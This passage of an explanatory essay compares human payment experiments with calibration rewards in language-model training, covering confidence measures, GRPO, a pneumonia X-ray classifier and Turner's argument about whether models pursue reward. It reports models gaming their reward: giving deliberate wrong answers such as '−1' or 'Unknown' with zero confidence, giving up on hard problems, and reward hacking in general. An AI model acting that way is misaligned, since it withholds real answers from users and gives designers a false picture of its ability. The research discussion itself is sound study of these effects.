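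The measure is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model withholds its low-confidence answers, expressed as a logarithm and averaged over all confidence thresholds. It compares each model with itself, so it leaves out the model's initial accuracy. The table compares GPT-5 with a version of the small model that Wu and colleagues tested on mathematics and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The last two rows follow from their figures.

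| | Mathematics, small model | Mathematics, GPT-5 | Facts, small model | Facts, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 39.5% | 68.0% | 5.8% | 43.8% |
| Gain from abstaining | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Brier score for a constant confidence | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
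| Right answers per wrong one after abstaining | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

On mathematics, the small model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and GPT-5 did little better at this than a constant confidence would have. But GPT-5 was slightly better calibrated, and it would still give more right answers per error if both models were allowed to abstain. On obscure facts, GPT-5 did better on every measure. The small model's confidence there averaged roughly 50%, but it was right only 6% of the time.

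Wu and colleagues trained their small model on mathematics with a calibration reward but only prompted GPT-5 for its confidence, so the comparison shows how much such training can add on a familiar subject. It gives weaker support to their broader claim that calibration is a skill independent of knowledge, because on factual questions the small model's calibration error was also well above the 0.31 of another large model, Grok 4.

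### More time to reason

Higher stakes made people in Nairobi take longer. With a model, an experimenter can directly change the amount of reasoning. More reasoning can help the model solve a mathematics problem or find a mistake. It can't provide an obscure fact the model never learned, but it might still reveal that the model is guessing.

Wu and colleagues' results on obscure facts include Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

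| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.9% | 30.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.284 | 0.214 |

Accuracy rose by less than a point, so calibration improved almost entirely because Claude stated different confidence levels. Thinking seems to have worked on this recall task much as writing down a reason against their own answer worked for Koriat and colleagues' participants, though nobody examined what Claude wrote. There was still plenty of room to improve, since stating 31% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.213, as good as the thinking version's.

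In Wang and colleagues' experiment, thinking helped in a different way. On Humanity's Last Exam, it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration error from 0.74 to 0.47 and its average confidence from 85% to 76%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy must have risen from about 11% to 29%. About two-thirds of the improvement in calibration would then have come from better answers and one-third from lower confidence.

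Better confidence estimates didn't lead to decisions that matched them more often. With thinking, DeepSeek's choices to answer or abstain matched its confidence 12% of the time, compared with 18% without it, because it lowered its confidence but kept answering. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the least responsive to stated penalties. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee useful confidence. On BeyondAIME, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next got 56% of the problems right, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

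Both comparisons only switch thinking on or off, so they can't show whether calibration keeps improving as a model thinks for longer or eventually gets worse. Comparing a model's long and short answers wouldn't settle this, because models may write more when a question is hard for them. The time the Nairobi students took raises the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite work that uses the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of its uncertainty. A fairer test would have the same model answer the same questions at several set reasoning lengths. If accuracy on recall questions stayed level, as it nearly did for Claude, any change in calibration would come from the model's stated confidence.

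## What the human results predict for models, and where the comparison fails

If a training reward works like a payment, the experiments on people should predict how it affects a model. The table lists five predictions, each with one line of evidence from models in training.

| Prediction | Result in people | In models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward helps most where the judge has usable information and isn't using it | Some partisans gave better answers for a few cents | Supported | He and colleagues' training made the answers a model chose to give much more accurate in hard mathematics, but barely on obscure facts |
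| A reward does little where the judge lacks a method | A month's income did not help students with abstract base-rate problems | Partly supported | Damani and colleagues' reward gave an AUROC of 0.67 in mathematics by itself and 0.78 after 500 worked examples |
| Having some reward matters more than its size | Large bonuses rarely improved on small ones | Contradicted for the weight on calibration, untested for the reward as a whole | When Tan and colleagues doubled that weight, accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 41% to zero |
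| The form of the reward adds its own bias | Possible gains raised confidence and possible losses lowered it | Supported | Bereket and Leskovec found a calibration error of 0.29 when the algorithm divided rewards by their spread, and 0.04 when it didn't |
| Better judges gain more | In some experiments, pay helped mainly skilled people | Untested | No experiment varied skill alone, and the indirect evidence conflicts |

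### Information that training fails to reach

One of Damani and colleagues' experiments poorly fits the prediction about unused information. Their correctness-only model had such information in its word probabilities, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. The researchers trained this model further with a reward for calibration alone, and applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence so that the training could not make the answers worse. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The model's stated confidence was now about right on average, but it still carried little information about which answers were wrong. Training answers and confidence together from the start had given an AUROC of 0.69.

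This is the model experiment closest to Lebreton and colleagues' work in Amsterdam, where the money appeared after people had chosen. Discrimination improved in people but hardly at all in the model.

Damani and colleagues suspect that correctness-only training leaves a model's outputs too uniform for a later reward to act on. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this by counting how many different confidence numbers a model gives for the same question during training. With three calibration rewards, including Damani and colleagues', the models gave few different numbers, and their Brier scores and calibration error improved while their AUROC got worse. Fine-tuning on examples beforehand doubled the number of different values they gave, and all three measures were then much better. A reward can only strengthen a report that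 the model sometimes makes, so a model may leave information unreported even when reporting it would earn a higher reward.

The same limit explains why the prediction about missing methods is only partly correct. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues' reward improved discrimination considerably even without worked examples. Training involves a great many attempts, and a method is unavailable to a model only if it almost never appears among them.

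### The size of a reward

The human finding about size concerns the whole payment, so the equivalent for a model would be to multiply the entire reward by ten. With standard GRPO, this would change almost nothing, because the standard deviation it divides by would also be ten times larger. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per question, only the sign of the difference between their rewards matters, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 1.

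Doubling only the calibration part of a reward, by contrast, changes which behavior earns the most. This led Tan and colleagues' model to give up on hard problems. The nearest equivalent in people would be to pay more for accurate predictions of recall but no more for recall itself.

A reward's influence on a model depends on how much it differs between attempts, so a reward can also lose its influence without being small. In Finlay and colleagues' model, this happened to the reward for confidence stated before reasoning. Every attempt at a question had the same target, and the stated numbers hardly varied, so the rewards hardly varied either. The rewards for correctness and for confidence after answering varied much more and dominated training. The early confidence numbers collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. We can't predict this effect from the experiments on people, because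 a person can respond to a payment without first trying several answers and comparing what each one earned.

### Do better models gain more?

Damani and colleagues' three models give a rough comparison, since they differ in much besides skill. After correctness-only training, Qwen3-8B got 66% of the unfamiliar questions right, Qwen2.5-7B 54% and OLMo-2-7B 51%. Using the calibration reward instead raised AUROC by 0.09 for Qwen3-8B, 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B. The most accurate model therefore gained least, but its AUROC was the highest under both rewards, reaching 0.71 with the calibration reward.

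Another of their experiments suggests that weaker judges benefit more from an analysis of uncertainty. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict from a model's output whether its answer was right. The two smaller classifiers did better when the output included such an analysis. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well without it, presumably because it could detect the weak points in a solution by itself.

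*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compares models in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They were trained for calibration by distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's outputs, rather than with a calibration reward. The larger models settled within 50 steps. The smallest learned less smoothly, but its calibration still improved meaningfully. A fair test of the prediction would apply the same calibration reward to every model in such a family and measure AUROC before and after.

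### A payment motivates a judge, and training changes one

A person hears about a payment before judging and can respond to it from the first question. A reward can't affect a model's first outputs in training, because it arrives only after the model has answered. It then changes the model's parameters, and that change remains when the rewards stop, whereas a payment to a person may stop working when the money stops. Nearly all the test results for trained models in the preceding sections come from models that no longer received any reward.

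Training can also build skill, which an hour in a laboratory rarely does. Damani and colleagues' model produced 640,000 outputs in its main training run, so a useful method that appeared in one of every thousand outputs would have appeared about 640 times. By contrast, a student in Nairobi answered only two questions with the bonus at stake. Months of paid practice would be a better human comparison, but few of the experiments on people lasted that long.

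A model can adapt to a reward rule without understanding it. The students in Pittsburgh misreported more when they learned how the payment worked, and the participants in the memory experiments had to pass a test on the rule. Damani and colleagues gave a model a guessing game without describing the scoring. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw and stated its confidence. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence if it was very unsure. With a squared-error reward, the model predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With a logarithmic reward, which favors a deliberately wrong answer over a real attempt when success is unlikely, it answered "−1" almost every time.

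Mood and attitudes to risk may explain some of the bias in people's reports. A model's reward comes after its answer, so it cannot affect the model's mood beforehand, but the training algorithm can produce similar distortions. When GRPO divides rewards by their spread, the model becomes overconfident, as if only the frequency of wins mattered and not the size of losses. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how widely the scores for each outcome are spread. Since that spread depends on the model's current forecasts, the model's apparent attitude to risk can change during training.

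### An X-ray classifier that learns as if learning were costly

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) makes a more formal case for treating training as an incentive. It applies economic models of human learning to a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Such a program learns by reducing a penalty, called the loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Economists usually have to guess what a person wants, but the designer of a classifier chooses the loss and can vary it.

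Their "as if" model describes the classifier's behavior without claiming to describe what happens inside the program. The classifier behaves as if it formed a belief about each X-ray, reported the number with the lowest expected loss, and weighed the benefit of learning more against a cost. They call this cost a pseudo-cost because it need not correspond to computing time or any other real expense.

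The data consisted of 112,120 X-rays, 1.27% of them labeled as showing pneumonia. If the classifier reports a probability a, the loss is −w log(a) for an X-ray with pneumonia and −(1 − w) log(1 − a) for one without. Engineers often set the weight w high so that the program takes the rare disease seriously. If the true probability is p, the report with the lowest expected loss satisfies

a/(1 − a) = [w/(1 − w)] × [p/(1 − p)].

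With w = 0.5, the best report is the true probability. With w = 0.99, the odds implied by the best report are 99 times the true odds, so for an X-ray with the average 1.27% chance of pneumonia, the best report is 56%.

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025), the published version, compares the classifier's reports with this formula. The reports matched it closely at weights of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Heavier weights raised every report but kept the X-rays in the same order, so this step alone did not change AUROC. In Amsterdam, a possible gain had also raised confidence whether the evidence was strong or weak. But here the classifier's designer knows the formula and can undo the shift exactly.

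The researchers then asked whether the loss also changed what the classifier learned. If training simply finds the best classifier available, then when classifiers are scored with a given weight, the one trained with that weight should do best. They trained the classifier 400 times with each of three weights and averaged the predictions. They used the formula to convert each set of predictions into the best reports for every weight. The table shows the resulting losses, multiplied by 100, with lower values being better.

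| Weight used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The classifier trained with a weight of 0.7 did best in every row. Even on the 0.99 score, training with 0.7 and converting the reports afterward worked better than training with 0.99. The researchers could therefore reject the idea that training picks the best of a fixed set of possibilities (p = 0.001), although the losses within a row differ by less than half a percent.

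A penalty for learning would explain the pattern. Suppose the classifier trained with 0.7 had learned more and incurred a larger penalty. In the table's units, the extra learning is worth 0.012 under the 0.7 loss and only 0.005 under the 0.99 loss. If the added penalty is between those values, the extra learning is worthwhile only under the 0.7 loss. Caplin and colleagues note that other economists have found people's behavior consistent with the same general model.

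The support for costly learning is much weaker than the evidence against the simpler idea. The researchers could not reject costly learning, but the pattern it requires appeared in only 53% of resamples of their data. They counter that costly learning could easily have failed the test, since any other matching of classifiers to weights would have broken the pattern.

The program may also have learned less simply because it was learning mostly from a small share of the images. With a weight of 0.99, about 1,400 X-rays with pneumonia count for more than the other 110,000 or so combined, and averaging over many runs doesn't add images. The economists' definition of a cost is broad enough to cover this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which builds on their work, also counts limited capacity and difficulties in optimization as costs. With a definition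 that broad, saying that learning is costly mostly restates that the program learned less.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as having one incentive for two tasks, learning about the cases and choosing what to report. It compares training with a 99-to-1 weight against training without weights and adjusting the reports afterward. The second method gave a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run. It also did better on a standard image-recognition test with a different kind of network. The paper's explanation is that a loss that inflates every report also reduces the benefit of telling cases apart.

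This may apply to stated confidence. A designer who wants a cautious language model could reward cautious reports in training, or could train with a symmetric rule and lower the model's stated confidence afterward. Tan and colleagues' results offer slight support for the second option, since Qwen2.5-3B was much less accurate on hard mathematics when trained with the reward that penalized confident errors most severely than when trained with the symmetric one. But Tan and colleagues did not test adjusting the reports afterward.

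### Does a model pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against the idea that a trained system wants its reward. In the algorithms he discusses, reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen whatever computation led to it. He proposes calling it a "cognition-updater", since the word "reward" suggests something pleasant to work toward.

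Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens what the robot was computing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a plan to get it pressed.

On this view, training with a Brier penalty gives a model habits that scored well on its training questions, such as stating low confidence when a paragraph is missing, rather than the goal of getting a good Brier score. Such habits can suit a new test by luck. Damani and colleagues' model trained only for correctness states at least 85% confidence in nearly every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.09 on a test of common sense, where it was right about 90% of the time, but 0.88 on obscure facts. The error of the model trained with the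 calibration reward also varied, and was 0.06 on trivia and 0.34 on obscure facts.

Some readers replied that training selects for reward. They argued that once a system understands its situation, doing whatever it expects to earn reward should outperform just doing the task, so training should gradually favor that policy. Turner answered that training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction but produced people who care about much else. His critics thought humans were a weak analogy, because human motives have many sources besides seeking high reward. The dispute is hard to settle in the abstract because both sides are predicting what a learning process will happen to find.

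Another objection is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, a view that *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, attributes to the writer Gwern. Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the calibration experiments, is one of these methods, so his account of the mechanism applies to those experiments even if Gwern is right about other algorithms.

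Critics also cite reward hacking, since language models often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to score well from acting to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and only the second would contradict him. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence is an example of the first, and training would strengthen that answer whether or not the model had any notion of a reward. But Turner has given up one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would not know about rewards early in training. Language models have already read about them by then. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

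A calibration experiment could help separate habits from aims. Researchers could train a model with squared error, then tell it in the prompt that it will be scored on the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome. The best report under that rule is always 0% or 100%, so a model trying to improve its score would move to the extremes, while a model acting from habit would keep reporting values such as 60%. The prompt would have to describe the rule without recommending a response, because otherwise a model that merely follows instructions would move too.

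### What survives both arguments

The economists and Turner disagree less than their language suggests. Caplin and colleagues claim only that a classifier acts as if it responded to incentives, and Turner accepts that rewards shape what a system does. One reply to his essay distinguishes what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained model optimizes. Calculations about scoring rules concern the algorithm. They show which report training favors, whether or not the model has goals. They correctly predicted the inflated pneumonia scores, and they explain why rewarding calibration alone produces deliberate wrong answers.

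These predictions depend on two conditions that have no close equivalent in people. The language model must sometimes produce the better report, and the training algorithm must preserve the relative sizes of the rewards. Standard GRPO violates the second condition. A language model that says 99% whenever the true chance is 70% could reduce its penalty by saying 70% instead. Caplin and colleagues' theoretical model rules out such easy improvements, and they acknowledge that consistently overconfident algorithms would fail their tests.

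Explanations based on motivation don't carry over to models. A larger bonus made the students in Nairobi spend longer on the next question, on every kind of task, but a larger training reward cannot make a model work harder on the question in front of it. The outputs of Damani and colleagues' model did grow longer during training, as its analyses of uncertainty improved, but the model had learned to make that extra effort. Whether it does so on a new kind of question depends on how well the habit generalizes, and the size of the training reward is weak evidence of that.

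The evidence from people is therefore most useful for predicting how the form of a reward will distort reports. It is less useful for predicting skill, because training can give models some of what people can't gain in an hour of paid work. The idea that learning takes effort may eventually help explain what models fail to learn, but so far the only support for it is very small differences in one X-ray experiment and a follow-up that tested the practical advice more directly than the theory.
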